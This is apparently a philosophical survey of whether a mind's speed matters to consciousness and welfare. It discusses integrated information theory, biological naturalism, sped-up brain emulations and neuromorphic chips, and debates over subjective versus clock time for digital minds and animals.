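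The theory fits none of the three views about speed exactly. It does not support the absolute-timescale view, because a uniform change of speed leaves phi the same. It also requires no coupling to an outside world, and Tononi and Koch note that a familiar face is just as meaningful in a dream. It agrees with the relative-dynamics view about uniform speeding, but only for changes in the physical system itself. If an analog chip and a digital computer ran the same brain model with the same real-time factor, the theory might still attribute a rich experience to the chip and almost none to the computer.

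### Objections to the choice of grain

*Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) challenges the theory's conclusion about computers with variations on a thought experiment in which surgeons gradually replace a person's neurons with artificial ones. Suppose each replacement contains a tiny digital processor and responds to its neighbours exactly as the old neuron did, with the same delays. The person goes on talking and acting as before. Yet the replacements may not qualify as macro units in place of the neurons, because a macro unit must be internally integrated and the theory's supporters expect digital processors to break up into small complexes. The person's experience might then disappear even though nothing had changed at the speed and scale at which neurons interact.

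Many functionalists would take this as a reason to reject the theory. Its supporters can accept the result, since they already deny that behaviour is a reliable guide to experience in unfamiliar machines. Still, the result points to what seems to be a drawback of the internal requirement on macro units. The requirement prevents theorists from assembling a subject out of nearly unconnected parts, but it also makes experience depend on events inside a unit that have no effect on the rest of the brain.

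In *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson objects to the mathematics behind the claim that a coarse grain can score higher than a fine one. If a macro unit is on only when both of its micro units are on, and all four states of the micro units are equally likely, the macro unit is on a quarter of the time. But Marshall and colleagues treat on and off as equally likely when they calculate phi for macro units. Aaronson holds that the probabilities of the macro states should follow from those of the micro states. By a standard theorem, a summary of the micro states then cannot carry more information than the micro states do.

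The theorem does not by itself prove that phi must be greatest at the finest grain, because Aaronson was criticising Hoel's work on causation and phi is not simply an amount of information. Hoel's defenders can also argue that to test what a switch does, one should try it on and off equally often, however rarely it is on in normal use. That seems a sensible way to measure the switch's causal power, but it is less clear that the same convention must determine how long a moment of experience lasts.

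The dispute matters a great deal for human brains, because if the finest grain had the most phi, the theory would place human experience at the level of molecules and nanoseconds, which its supporters reject. It matters less when a whole system is sped up uniformly. Running every process 1,000 times faster would make the grain with the most phi 1,000 times shorter and leave its phi the same, whichever grain that is.

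## What biological naturalists say about the rates of living processes

According to integrated information theory, a silicon chip with the right physical connections could have much the same experience as a brain. Most biological naturalists doubt this because they think experience depends on something about living tissue. To explain what, they often point out that brains change continuously, that neurons have to keep themselves alive while they signal, and that small differences in timing affect what a brain does. This explanation contains three claims, though it can sound like the single claim that experience needs the speed of life. Biological naturalists defend the claim about speed the least.

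### Continuity, metabolism and rate

- **The continuity claim:** experience needs processes that change continuously in physical time, not stored numbers that a machine updates in steps.
- **The metabolism claim:** experience needs processes bound up with metabolism, the chemistry by which living things obtain energy and rebuild themselves.
- **The rate claim:** experience needs the actual speeds of ion channels, diffusion and other biochemical processes, or speeds close to them.

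Only the rate claim is a version of the absolute-timescale view. Different systems meet different combinations of these conditions:

| System | Changes continuously | Has a metabolism | Runs at biological rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A living brain | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| BrainScaleS | Yes | No | No |
| Dynap-SEL, an analog chip with slow circuits | Yes | No | Roughly |
| The cortical microcircuit on SpiNNaker in 2019 | No | No | For its spikes |
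| An imagined living brain with all its chemistry 1,000 times faster | Yes | Yes | No |

The common comparison with a simulated stomach, which digests nothing, supports the claim about metabolism better than the claim about rate. A python may take a week to digest a meal and a shrew only hours, but both really digest, because acids and enzymes break down the food. If experience needs real chemistry as digestion does, it might also be able to happen at different speeds.

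John Searle, who named biological naturalism, was not committed to the rate claim. He held that brains cause experience, so anything else that causes it must have causal powers at least equal to the brain's in that respect. In his 1990 article in *Scientific American*, he compared this to replacing a petrol engine with an electric one. The new engine needs at least as much power to drive the car as fast, but it can work differently. Searle left it to neuroscience to discover what the brain's relevant powers are. He could have accepted the rate claim if one of them turned out to depend on processes lasting 10 milliseconds, but he gave no argument that any of them does.

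### Order is not enough

Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, gives timing as one reason to doubt that experience is a computation. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), he points out that a Turing machine's computation depends only on the order of its steps, whereas a brain's activity also depends on how it unfolds over time. The brain's electrical fields vary continuously, some of its chemical signals diffuse freely, and its neurons respond to fine differences in timing. If experience depends on any of this, a program could reproduce the order of events and still lack something essential to experience.

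This is a reasonable objection to the view that only order matters, but it doesn't count against a change of speed. On a chip that speeds everything up uniformly, a neuron still responds to fine differences in timing, because those differences shrink in proportion to the neuron's time constant. A supporter of the relative-dynamics view can therefore accept Seth's point. Buonomano's argument that experience needs continuous time also doesn't specify a rate.

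Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru defend a position they call biological computationalism, which Research in Estonia's *Biological computation* (2026) presents as a third path between computational functionalism and biological naturalism. They think that brains compute, but in a way that differs from a digital computer. In the summary that Dror and colleagues give, this kind of computation has three features:

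- Continuous changes and discrete events influence each other, which Milinkovic and Aru call hybrid computation.
- Processes at different scales, from molecules to the whole brain, cannot be separated.
- The brain's activity and its physical structure keep reshaping each other.

In a talk about his paper with Aru, *On Biological and Artificial Consciousness*, Milinkovic describes neurons that never spike. They combine the spikes of many other neurons into a smoothly varying voltage, which can carry more information per second than a series of spikes and uses less energy. He also says that in living systems "computational time is physical time". He probably means that a neuron's changes happen directly in time, without a program that counts steps of simulated time, since he contrasts living systems with digital ones that only approximate continuity. In that sense, a BrainScaleS membrane also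 computes in physical time, only faster than a neuron. He could instead mean that a computation must take a particular number of milliseconds.

### The work of staying alive

A cell's molecules can be arranged in far more ways that would leave it dead than in ways that would make it work, so a cell decays without constant repair. It stays alive by taking in fuel and using the energy to rebuild its parts and its boundary. Unlike a cell, a factory that makes cars or a computer that produces outputs does not make itself.

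Seth bases his positive case for biological naturalism on this difference. On his account, a brain perceives by predicting its sensory signals and correcting the predictions. Some of these predictions are about the body's condition and help keep it within safe limits, and Seth suggests that moods and emotions depend on them. He thinks the need to stay alive extends down to single neurons, so there is no clear line between what a brain does and what it is made of. For example, he cites a finding that some spikes may protect a neuron from a build-up of damaging oxygen compounds.

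In one of Seth's scenarios for artificial consciousness, experience depends on things like continuous change and precise timing, which another material might also provide. In a stronger scenario, which his argument favours, experience depends on being alive. Neither scenario specifies a speed, and he allows that life need not be based on carbon. Staying alive does involve rates, but a cell survives because its metabolism repairs it as quickly as it falls apart, and known organisms do this at very different speeds. Well-fed gut bacteria can divide every 20 minutes, while some microbes deep beneath the seafloor seem to take centuries to replace their own material.

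The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, of the University of Sydney, also connects experience with metabolism. In *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* (2016), he describes the inside of a cell as a "molecular storm", a phrase from the biophysicist Peter Hoffman. Water molecules strike each larger molecule trillions of times a second, with far more force than the cell's own machinery can exert. The cell works by nudging this random motion in useful directions. Hoffman argues that machinery of this kind can run entirely by itself only at a scale of nanometres, or millionths of a millimetre.

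Searle thought that a computer only simulates thinking, whereas Godfrey-Smith thinks that it can really perceive, learn and remember in a broad sense, though differently from an animal. A neuron changes slightly whenever it is active, so the same stimulus produces a different pattern of spikes each time. Engineers design computers to change in this way only when a program makes them. Godfrey-Smith counts such details as part of what a system does, and regards his view as a kind of functionalism in which fine details of function matter more than most functionalists think.

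Rosa Cao, another philosopher, argues in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (2022) that the brain's information processing and metabolism became entangled through evolution, so that few other materials could do everything that brain tissue does. One of Cao's examples is nitric oxide, a small molecule that passes straight through cell membranes and affects many neurons near the one that released it. Blood vessels also release and absorb it. A silicon neuron would have to detect nitric oxide, or a simulated version of it, at an impractical number of places.

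Such entanglement also occurs outside living things. Seth mentions the engineer Adrian Thompson, who used a process modelled on evolution to configure computer chips. Some of the designs worked only at certain room temperatures, so Thompson tried to make them more robust by evolving them in refrigerators set to different temperatures. A trial-and-error process can use any physical property that happens to help, including the speed of a particular component. This explains why brains could be hard to copy in another material, but not why experience would need the properties that evolution happened to use.

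### Where speed does come up

Cao explains in a note that speed matters to a mind because we partly define behaviour by its timing, and because many mental states can perform their function only if they respond quickly enough and keep in step with other processes or with the surroundings. Cao cites Dennett's chapter on fast thinking in support. Cao's argument is close to the coupling view, since keeping in step depends on the ratio between two speeds. Cao limits the argument to whether another material could have the brain's functional organisation, and takes no position on whether a system with the same organisation would have the same experience.

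In a 2023 talk to New York University's Mind, Ethics, and Policy Program, *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, Godfrey-Smith argues that no other material could duplicate a brain perfectly, because there would always be small differences in timing. He says that if a process that underlies an experience lasted a millisecond longer in the copy, the experience would be very slightly different too.

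That seems right if it means that the experience itself would last a millisecond longer. By the same reasoning, an experience that lasts a second in a brain would last a millisecond in a copy that ran 1,000 times faster. This large difference in objective duration does not imply that the copy has no experience or that red looks different to it. Godfrey-Smith's example also lengthens one process relative to others, so it changes the proportions that matter on the relative-dynamics view.

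He gives more weight to rhythms that spread across large parts of a brain. Martyna Grabowska and colleagues showed fruit flies a large object and a small one that flickered at different rates. Flies usually prefer larger objects, and their brain activity normally followed the large object's flicker more closely. The team then linked the small object with reward by using light to switch on a reward circuit in each fly's brain. The flies now attended more to the small object, and a natural brain rhythm of 20 to 30 cycles per second synchronized with its flicker.

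Godfrey-Smith suggests that such rhythms help to combine sensation, mood and bodily awareness into a single experience. Ned Block objects that if the rhythms matter so much, flickering electric lights ought to have obvious effects on experience. Godfrey-Smith calls this a good question and leaves it open. The frequency of 20 to 30 cycles per second is the one found in flies, and he does not present it as a requirement for experience. If the fly and both objects ran 1,000 times faster, the rhythm could still lock onto the flicker.

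*Is artificial consciousness achievable?* (2024) treats speed as a difference between brains and computers that might count against machine consciousness. Signals in a brain travel more slowly than sound, while those in a computer approach the speed of light. Drawing on the neuroscientist Cyriel Pennartz, the paper suggests that a computer may handle so much data in parallel that it can do without the integrated, conscious processing that people need for some tasks. This argument implies that speed might make experience unnecessary, not that it would prevent it. It also has little force against a sped-up brain emulation, which would keep the brain's integrated processing and run it faster.

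### How living processes hold one another to their speeds

None of these arguments gets as far as the rate claim, but their examples of entangled processes suggest a better argument for it:

1. Experience needs an organisation that includes the brain's chemistry as well as its spikes.
2. The processes in that organisation constrain one another, so each works properly only if the others run at suitable speeds.
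3. Speeding up one process alone therefore breaks the organisation.
4. The laws of chemistry allow only small changes in the speed of the whole.
5. So only a system that runs at roughly biological rates can have the organisation that experience needs.

A functionalist will reject the first premise if it means that the chemistry must be real. The second and third premises have much better support. To see why, suppose that someone made the ion channels in a living human brain open and close 1,000 times faster, so that the neurons charged their membranes and fired 1,000 times faster, and that nothing else in the brain changed.

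Diffusion would fall behind first. A molecule that moves at random takes a time of about

t = x² / 6D

to spread a distance x, where D is its diffusion coefficient. For nitric oxide, D is roughly 3,000 square micrometres per second, so the molecule takes about 6 milliseconds to spread 10 micrometres, around the width of a neuron's cell body. To neurons running 1,000 times faster, this would be a delay of 6 seconds. Nitric oxide affects how synapses change with use, and the signal would now arrive long after the activity that triggered it.

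The brain would also run out of energy. Each spike lets sodium into the neuron, and molecular pumps use fuel to push it out again. A human brain uses about 20 watts. If it used 1,000 times as much, it would produce 20 kilowatts of heat, enough to warm its tissue by about 4 °C every second unless something carried the heat away. To supply the fuel and oxygen, the heart would have to send it about 12 litres of blood per second.

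Energy limits already affect how neurons work at normal speed. Milinkovic cites evidence that some neurons adjust their firing by changing their potassium channels rather than adding sodium channels, because this uses less energy per spike. He argues that energy limits help determine which computation a neuron performs, so a neuron with more energy would not simply run the same computation faster.

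Slower chemical feedback would go wrong as well. Adenosine, which cells produce as they use energy, builds up around active neurons and makes many of them fire less. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) uses it as an example of how a neuron's past energy use affects its present behaviour. In a simple model, the amount of adenosine, a, changes according to

da/dt = p − r · a

where p is the rate of production and r is the fraction that the tissue removes per unit of time. The amount settles at p/r. If the neurons used energy 1,000 times faster but removal stayed at its old rate, the model would settle at 1,000 times the normal amount, and the neurons would fall almost silent long before it got there. The replacement of worn-out proteins, which normally takes days, would fall behind too.

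Some changes of speed do less damage. Rosenberg (2018), in *Can we make sense of subjective experience in metabolically situated cognitive processes?*, argues that Godfrey-Smith's account fails largely because metabolism is organised in modules. If the modules are fairly independent, some could change speed without upsetting the rest. Cao also mentions philosophers who think that one change in a system can make up for another. The crab's stomach rhythm is an example, since it keeps its proportions even though warming speeds up its component processes by different amounts. But evolution has adapted that rhythm to few-fold changes in speed, so it is not evidence that a brain could adjust to a 1,000-fold change in the speed of its channels alone.

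### Speeding up all the chemistry together

The examples all concern a mismatch between one rate and another. If p and r both increase by a factor of 1,000, adenosine settles at the same amount as before, only sooner. Similarly, if every diffusion coefficient and reaction rate were 1,000 times larger, each substance would reach the same concentrations at the same places in a thousandth of the time. As with the equations for BrainScaleS, speeding everything up equally preserves the pattern. Fuel would have to arrive and heat would have to leave 1,000 times faster, but the processes inside the brain would keep the same rates relative to one another.

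The first three steps of the argument therefore support a demanding form of the relative-dynamics view, in which the relative rates that matter include those of diffusion, energy supply and repair. The rate claim also depends on the fourth step, that chemistry does not allow all these processes to speed up by the same large factor.

Chemistry seems to rule out a living cell that runs 1,000 times faster at body temperature. At a given temperature, how fast a molecule diffuses depends mainly on its size and on the viscosity of the fluid around it. For everything to diffuse 1,000 times faster, the water in the cell would need a thousandth of its normal viscosity, making it more than 20 times less viscous than air. Some enzymes already process molecules almost as fast as diffusion delivers them, so better enzymes would not help.

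Diffusion time is proportional to the square of the distance, so shrinking a brain about 32-fold in every direction would cut diffusion times 1,000-fold. But its cell membranes, normally about 5 nanometres thick, would then be about as thick as a single atom. Heating would not work either, because it speeds up different processes by different amounts and would destroy the brain long before their rates rose 1,000-fold.

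So a brain made of ordinary living tissue has to run at roughly the speed it does, but this does not show that experience requires that speed. If experience needs the chemistry of that tissue, it will occur at biological rates whether or not it needs those rates too. The fifth step of the argument is true only of systems made from the same materials. Godfrey-Smith does not insist on particular elements or molecules, and Seth allows for life with a different chemistry. If such life is possible, it might have different rates.

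### A brain built like BrainScaleS

BrainScaleS circuits avoid most of these mismatches because they leave out the processes that would be too slow. They use no nitric oxide or adenosine, and they run on mains power. An engineer could add a signal that, like adenosine, slowed a neuron's firing after heavy use, and could make it build up and clear 1,000 times faster too. This would restore one of the missing ratios between the speeds of different processes without giving the chip a metabolism.

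Suppose engineers used such circuits to model every neuron and synapse in a human brain and ran the model 1,000 times faster than a living brain. The last column of the table covers the same machine with its circuits slowed to the speed of living neurons. All the verdicts are inferences from each author's arguments, not the authors' own statements.

| Author | Inferred verdict on the fast machine | Would slowing it to biological speed change the verdict? |
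|---|---|---|
| Searle | Open, because its neurons do not run a program but may lack the brain's causal powers | Only if those powers depend on speed |
| Godfrey-Smith | No reason to expect experience like ours | A little, because its timing would be closer to a brain's |
| Seth | Probably no experience, because it is not alive | No |
| Cao | Not the same functional organisation as a brain, with no verdict on experience | It would keep pace with ordinary surroundings but still lack the chemistry |
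| Milinkovic and Aru | Has hybrid computation but lacks other features of living brains | No |

BrainScaleS meets some of Milinkovic and Aru's criteria but not others. It combines continuous voltages with discrete pulses, which is at least a simple form of hybrid computation, and its synapses can change strength with use. But the silicon does not rebuild itself in response to its activity, and the circuits have no shortage of energy that would force processes at different scales to depend on one another. Slowing the circuits would not change any of this.

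Godfrey-Smith is more open to such a machine in a later talk than in his 2016 paper. He says a conscious artificial system might not have to be alive, but would need brain-like patterns of activity that spread diffusely as well as connections between individual neurons. On BrainScaleS, neurons affect one another through pulses sent to particular targets. They could fall into a common rhythm, but without the diffuse electrical effects that help produce such rhythms in tissue. An engineer might be able to add these effects to hardware running at any speed.

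In Seth's scenarios, the machine might have experience if continuous change and precise timing are enough, but it does not if life is necessary. Neither conclusion depends on the rate claim. That claim would decide the answer only if someone attributed experience to the slow machine but not the fast one, and none of these five positions gives a clear reason to do that.

### Whether a difference in rates could matter

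*What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* argues that pointing to one of the many differences between brains and computers does not by itself show that the difference matters for consciousness. The paper divides biological naturalism into two types. According to Type A, a machine could process information exactly as a brain does, but only the living brain would be conscious. According to Type B, living tissue matters because it can process information in ways that no machine could.

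The paper objects to Type A on the grounds that no experiment could support it. If surgeons replaced part of a patient's brain with a chip that processed information in the same way, the patient would give the same answers in every experiment, so nothing observable would show whether experience had changed. Real implants already raise a milder version of the problem. Researchers have stimulated a blind patient's visual cortex through electrodes, and they know only from the patient's reports that this produced visual experiences. Supporters of Type A would always have to wonder whether such reports were true.

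Type B can lead to experiments, but its supporters must show both that a feature is unique to living things and that experience changes when the feature does. According to the paper, current proposals usually show at most one. For example, experiments link the way a neuron's branches combine their inputs to consciousness, but nobody has shown that a machine could not do the same.

Block points out that the replacement argument is circular, because if experience depends on the material, it might change even though the patient's reports stay the same. Seth adds that a person's experience can change without the person noticing. He also thinks an appeal to biology can be justified if it explains features of experience, such as why emotions feel good or bad.

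Godfrey-Smith answers that the chip would not really do the same thing as the tissue it replaced, so small differences in timing would build up and change the patient's behaviour. David Chalmers has replied to such worries that neurons are noisy, so a replacement only has to respond in ways the original might have. Godfrey-Smith responds that neurons also change each time they are active, so differences between the replacement's history and the original's would accumulate.

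Godfrey-Smith's answer defends the metabolism claim well, but not the rate claim. Uniform speeding doesn't change the relative timing of events, so no such differences would build up, and a sped-up emulation would give the same reports. The rate claim therefore has the same problem as Type A.

A different reply comes from Campero and colleagues, who classify 14 objections to digital consciousness by how much they would rule out. Their classification separates the three claims quite clearly:

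| Claim | Nearest objection in the classification | What would follow if it were right |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity | Experience needs analog processing | No digital system could be conscious, though neuromorphic hardware might be |
| Metabolism | Experience needs the tangled complexity of living tissue | Digital consciousness would be unlikely in practice |
| Rate | Physical time matters | Digital consciousness would still be possible |

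On this classification, the rate claim is the least threatening to digital consciousness, because a digital machine could in principle run at whatever speed experience required. The 2019 SpiNNaker machine already simulated the spiking of a small piece of cortex at biological speed.

A biological naturalist can answer that hardware can match the speed of a brain's spikes without matching the speed of its chemistry. SpiNNaker updated each neuron's voltage every 0.1 milliseconds, and a water molecule can strike a protein many millions of times in that interval. Cao notes that simulating a single interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes a huge amount of computation, and that some simulations may be physically impossible in the time and space available. It might therefore be impossible to build a digital brain that reproduces all of a brain's chemistry in real time, even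 if one is possible in principle.

If somebody built one, it would satisfy the rate claim. Seth would still compare it to a simulated stomach, because its molecules would be numbers in memory and it would not use any fuel to rebuild itself. That objection is about metabolism, and it would apply however fast the machine ran.

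## The same life run in an hour and over decades: felt duration and welfare

Suppose these doubts are mistaken, and an accurate simulation of a person has the same sensations and thoughts in the same order at any speed. It may still be unclear how much experience each run contains, and so how much a fast life of pleasure or pain should count compared with a slow one.

Mogensen examines this with an imaginary woman called Simone. From birth to death, tiny probes record everything her nervous system does, down to the molecules. People then use the recordings to build a simulation of her neural activity and run it several times. Some runs take less than an hour and others decades. For the sake of argument, Mogensen grants that every run creates a new person who has exactly Simone's experiences.

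If Simone lived for 80 years, a run that takes an hour is about 700,000 times faster than her life was, and a headache that lasted six hours now lasts 31 milliseconds. Mogensen asks about welfare, meaning how well a life goes for the person living it, and only about the part that depends on how the life feels. In that respect, did the headache make both lives worse by the same amount?

### The case for subjective time

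Many people say yes. Neither Simone can tell which run she is in, and the headache feels the same in both. On this view, the right measure is subjective time, the time a person lives through from their own point of view. Simone's subjective time is 80 years in every run.

*Subjective Duration* (Lee 2013) describes a choice between two hour-long pains of equal intensity. Just before one of them, something doubles the speed of all the processing in your brain, so that the hour will be like two ordinary hours of pain. Lee thinks common sense recommends choosing the other pain.

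In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) apply this way of counting to digital minds, which they expect could think thousands or perhaps millions of times faster than people. If such a mind experiences thousands of subjective years in a calendar year, they argue, those subjective years are the right measure of what it gains from living longer. Speed is therefore one way for a digital mind to become what they call a super-beneficiary, a being superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being.

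Speed costs money, though. Shulman and Bostrom cite an estimate by Hanson that, up to speeds well above human ones, doubling a mind's speed takes close to twice the hardware. The hardware that runs one mind at 1,000 times human speed could then run about 1,000 minds at human speed. The table compares the two for one hour on the wall clock:

| Use of the hardware | Subjective time lived | Clock time of experience, added up |
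|---|---|---|
| 1,000 minds at human speed | 1,000 hours | 1,000 hours |
| One mind at 1,000 times human speed | 1,000 hours | 1 hour |

If welfare is measured in subjective time, running one mind faster is equal to running more minds at a slower speed, and the main difference is who benefits. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a faster speed gives more life to somebody who already exists, which matters on moral views that put existing people before possible ones. If welfare is measured in clock time, using the hardware to run one fast mind gives up almost all the good it could do and avoids almost all the harm.

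In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively state the principle behind the middle column. They suggest that running a computation in half the time produces the same quantity and quality of experience, while running it twice produces twice as much. Under these rules, the total depends on how many times Simone's life runs but not on the speed of each run.

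### Matching the moments of two lives

Mogensen thinks the intuition about Simone depends on the idea that two experiences are equally good or bad if the subject cannot tell them apart, and that this idea is harder to state than it looks. An experience that lasts for some time has many moments, so we have to decide which moment of one run to compare with which moment of the other.

One way to compare the two lives is to match moments that are equally far from the start by the clock. After 30 minutes, the Simone in the hour-long run is 40 years old and the Simone in the 80-year run is a newborn, so their experiences are easy to tell apart. The other way is to match moments at the same stage of life, such as age 40 in both runs. The experiences are then indistinguishable, but only because we have matched them by subjective time. Mogensen argues that each choice assumes what it was meant to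 prove, the first in favour of clock time and the second in favour of subjective time.

A defender of subjective time could try to avoid choosing by proposing that two experiences are equally bad if there is some way to pair their moments so that the subject could not tell the members of any pair apart. Mogensen answers with a very simple mind that has almost no memory. It comes into existence, feels a pain of constant intensity for one second, and ceases to exist. In another case, the same mind feels the same pain for two seconds. If we pair each time t in the one-second case with 2t in the two-second case, every moment has an indistinguishable partner. Yet the longer pain seems clearly worse, because it is otherwise just like the shorter one but lasts twice as long.

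This defeats the proposal that any pairing of moments will do, but it is a weaker objection to a defender who pairs moments by what is happening in the brain. If the simple mind runs at its normal speed in both cases, the longer pain involves about twice as many neural events, and half of them have no counterpart in the shorter one. In two runs of Simone's life, every neural event has exactly one counterpart. The defender can therefore count the two-second pain as worse and still treat Simone's lives as equal, so the simple mind is no longer a counterexample. Mogensen could fairly reply that this pairing isn't neutral either, since it assumes that the number of events matters and not how long they take.

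Lee considers almost the same pair of cases and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Lee thinks experience is a series of short units, each of which can represent a stretch of time, and that clock time makes no difference to how an experience feels. On this view, a steady pain of 5 minutes and one of 15 don't differ in any intrinsic feature of the experience, only in how long each seems to have lasted when the person looks back on it.

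Lee admits that this is hard to accept. If somebody promised to make you remember an hour of agony as brief, you would still dread the hour. The remembered length can also change depending on when you look back, and after a very disorienting pain you may have no impression of its length. Lee accepts these consequences and concludes that our ordinary preferences about amounts of pain may have no firm basis. Mogensen instead keeps the judgment that the longer pain is worse. Most people would be more reluctant to give up that judgment than a theory about the units of experience.

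### Two brains without a theory of computation

Another argument for treating Simone's lives as equal is that all the runs carry out the same computation, and the standard model of computation does not specify how long a computation takes. Mogensen replies that this mistakes a well-known limitation of the model for a fact about the mind. Experience takes place in time, so a model that leaves time out is presumably incomplete, and the omission does not show that duration is irrelevant.

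In an online discussion of the paper, Michael St. Jules offered a version of the case that does not mention computation. Two identical brains go through the same physical events, but one goes through them twice as fast. St. Jules thinks any plausible theory should give the two stretches of experience the same value.

This is an improvement, because people who think that brains do not compute can accept it. But it only states the intuition. The two brains differ only in duration, and whether duration matters is the point in dispute. Mogensen's complaint also applies to any description of the brain that lists its events without their durations. St. Jules asked what such a description fails to explain about consciousness, and Mogensen could name only the fact that experience unfolds in time. As Mogensen acknowledged, that fact alone does not show that a pain is worse if it takes longer.

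Mogensen therefore neither has nor claims to have a proof that clock time is the right measure, but challenges opponents to say what felt duration is and why anyone should care about it. Mogensen considers two theories, looks in each for a feature that makes time seem slow to a person when it changes, and then asks whether the normal level of that feature differs between kinds of minds.

### The speed of thought

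One theory, which generalises Phillips's explanation of emergencies, is that time seems slow when our thoughts are fast compared with events around us. A student whose steering failed at 60 miles per hour said the car seemed to take five minutes to stop, though it took only a few seconds. According to Phillips, people are directly aware of how much thinking they do during an event. The philosopher Valtteri Arstila, who holds a similar view, suggests they notice the change less directly, for example by finding that they can shift their attention or start a new movement unusually quickly.

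The theory distinguishes between a fast emulation whose surroundings speed up with it and one whose surroundings don't. Tomasik quotes a passage by Bostrom and Yudkowsky about an emulation that runs 1,000 times faster than a brain and watches our world through a camera. Its thoughts are fast compared with what it sees, so the world seems slow to it. In the hour-long run of Simone's life, her surroundings speed up along with her thoughts, so a conversation should feel as long to her as it did in her original life.

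Mogensen finds the theory plausible but denies that the relative speed of thought matters to welfare. If your thoughts race while your hand hurts, the pain is not worse merely because you have more thoughts while it lasts. Those thoughts may make the pain more intense, for instance if you imagine a disaster, but Mogensen's claim is about pains of equal intensity.

There is also no known unit for counting amounts of conscious thought in both a person and a very different mind. Mogensen likens comparing their amounts of thought to asking whether more charge has flowed through a wire than water through a pipe. The problem does not arise for copies of Simone, because they have the same thoughts, but it would make many such comparisons between species meaningless.

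### The number of frames

The other theory measures felt duration in units of experience. Merino-Rajme (2015), in *Featured Philosop-her*, starts from a party that seems to have only just begun when three hours have passed. Strangely, no part of the party seemed short or fast. The guests seemed to speak at a normal speed, and a falling glass did not seem to rush to the floor.

To explain this, Merino-Rajme divides experience into quanta, short stretches that we experience as tightly unified, such as the "ding-dong" of a doorbell. We form a rough impression of how many quanta have passed, counting only those we notice. At a good party, our attention is on the party, so we notice fewer quanta and the evening seems short. During a dull film, we notice more and the film seems long.

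If this is what felt duration is, it is a poor measure of welfare. Being too absorbed to notice the time did not cut a guest's pleasure in the party to a third. Mogensen mentions as one attraction of the measure that pleasant times tend to seem short and painful ones long. This could explain why some philosophers think an hour of intense suffering outweighs an hour of equally intense happiness. But judging by the party example, the measure would give this result by undervaluing pleasures that hold our attention.

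Mogensen therefore also considers a simpler version, in which each quantum, or frame, adds one unit of subjective time whether or not anyone notices it. White's objections make it doubtful that human experience comes in frames at all. But even if it does, and a faster mind has more of them per second, Mogensen argues that counting frames cannot be the basic way to measure pain, because a mind with continuous experience also seems possible. If we treat each unbroken stretch of its experience as one frame, eight hours of pain would be no worse for it than one second. If we say it has infinitely many frames, we cannot compare its longer and shorter pains by counting. We therefore need some other reason to care about the number of frames.

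Shorter frames might make a pain worse because they capture more detail. Suppose a pain switches between intensities of 8 and 2, and a mind with long frames feels only the average, 5. Some philosophers think badness rises faster than intensity. If it rises with the square, the averaged pain has a badness of 25, while the detailed one alternates between 64 and 4, an average of 34, so the mind with shorter frames is worse off. But Mogensen knows of no evidence that a coarse-grained pain feels like the average of a finer one, and a steady pain would be no worse with shorter frames.

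### Pain with gaps in it

Another reason to care about the number of frames would be that experience has gaps. Perhaps each frame contains a brief burst of pain, followed by an interval without experience that we never notice. Let each burst last x milliseconds and each gap y milliseconds. Pain then fills x/(x + y) of the time. If the bursts come faster but stay the same length, the gaps shrink and more of each second hurts. Once there are no gaps left, pain fills all of the time, so the most that a faster rate can do is to multiply the pain by

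(x + y)/x = 1 + y/x

If pain comes in 20-millisecond bursts with 80-millisecond gaps, there are ten bursts a second and pain fills a fifth of the time. At 20 bursts a second it fills two fifths, and at 50 it is continuous, so a faster rate can make the pain at most five times worse. A faster rate could make pain 1,000 times worse only if what we take to be constant pain actually filled no more than one millisecond of every second. Nobody knows how long the bursts and gaps really are, but Mogensen thinks the limit is a reason to doubt that pain could be millions of times worse for a fast digital mind.

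The effect disappears for Simone because uniform speeding shortens both the bursts of pain and the gaps between them, so the share of each second that contains pain does not change. Mogensen points out that even where the effect does occur, the pain is worse because it fills more clock time. This supports using clock time as the measure, corrected for gaps we had overlooked.

St. Jules has suggested a way around the limit, which *Draft Amnesty Week Response to Mogenson on Subjective Time* also discusses. If each burst is instantaneous, the bursts have a total duration of zero however much they hurt, so we would have to count them instead. Twice as many bursts would then mean twice as much pain, with no upper limit. The suggestion is consistent, but nobody has evidence that experience consists of instants. It also brings back the problem of comparing such a mind with a continuous one.

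### The amount of information

We could count information instead of thoughts or frames. A mind that takes in more detail each second might have more experience each second, and the total would be the same in every run of Simone's life. Lee lists four things "information" could mean: how improbable the perceived scene was, how large a representation it needs, how finely the senses can divide space or time, and how many events the brain could use to judge duration.

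Lee argues that none of them constitutes felt duration. Hearing separates events more finely than vision does, yet time does not seem to pass more slowly in what we hear. Closing your eyes removes a huge amount of information without making time seem to speed up. A creature with no internal clock could have very detailed experiences and no sense of how long they lasted, and one with a dedicated clock could sense duration without tracking information at all. Lee concludes that if information affects how long things seem to last, it is probably because the brain sometimes uses it as a clue to how much time has passed.

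These examples are good objections to the theory that how long an experience feels depends on how much information it contains. They don't rule out information as a measure of how much experience there is, and Lee allows that it may be an interesting one. But it has a clear weakness as a measure of welfare, because a dull ache contains little information however long it lasts, and its badness does not seem to depend on how much detail it has.

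### Weighing the pains of animals

The same dispute affects living animals. In 2020 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares the moral importance of different species, published a report by Jason Schukraft on the subjective experience of time. Schukraft estimates a 70 percent chance that species experience time differently in ways that matter morally. He suggests, from evidence about nerves, reactions and the speed of the senses, that songbirds and honeybees may have 2 to 10 times as many subjective moments per second as people. If so, a minute of pain is 2 to 10 times worse for them, other things being equal.

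Ranking animals by brain size or number of neurons tends to put large mammals first. Ranking them by subjective time gives a very different order, so the choice of measure could affect where animal charities spend their money. But the evidence is thin. Schukraft, in *Research Summary The Subjective Experience of Time*, calls the research speculative and says that only a handful of studies have directly investigated differences in subjective time in people, and none in other animals.

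Schukraft defends the use of subjective time by comparing it with intensity. Two animals may receive the same electric shock, and one may feel more pain. We care about the pain and not the voltage, so perhaps we should also care about how long the pain feels and not how long it lasts. Mogensen replies that the comparison fits clock time just as well. The duration of the shock corresponds to the voltage, and the duration of the pain, which we can measure in ordinary seconds, corresponds to the pain. This seems right, because the comparison shows only that we should measure the experience and not its cause, which both sides already accept.

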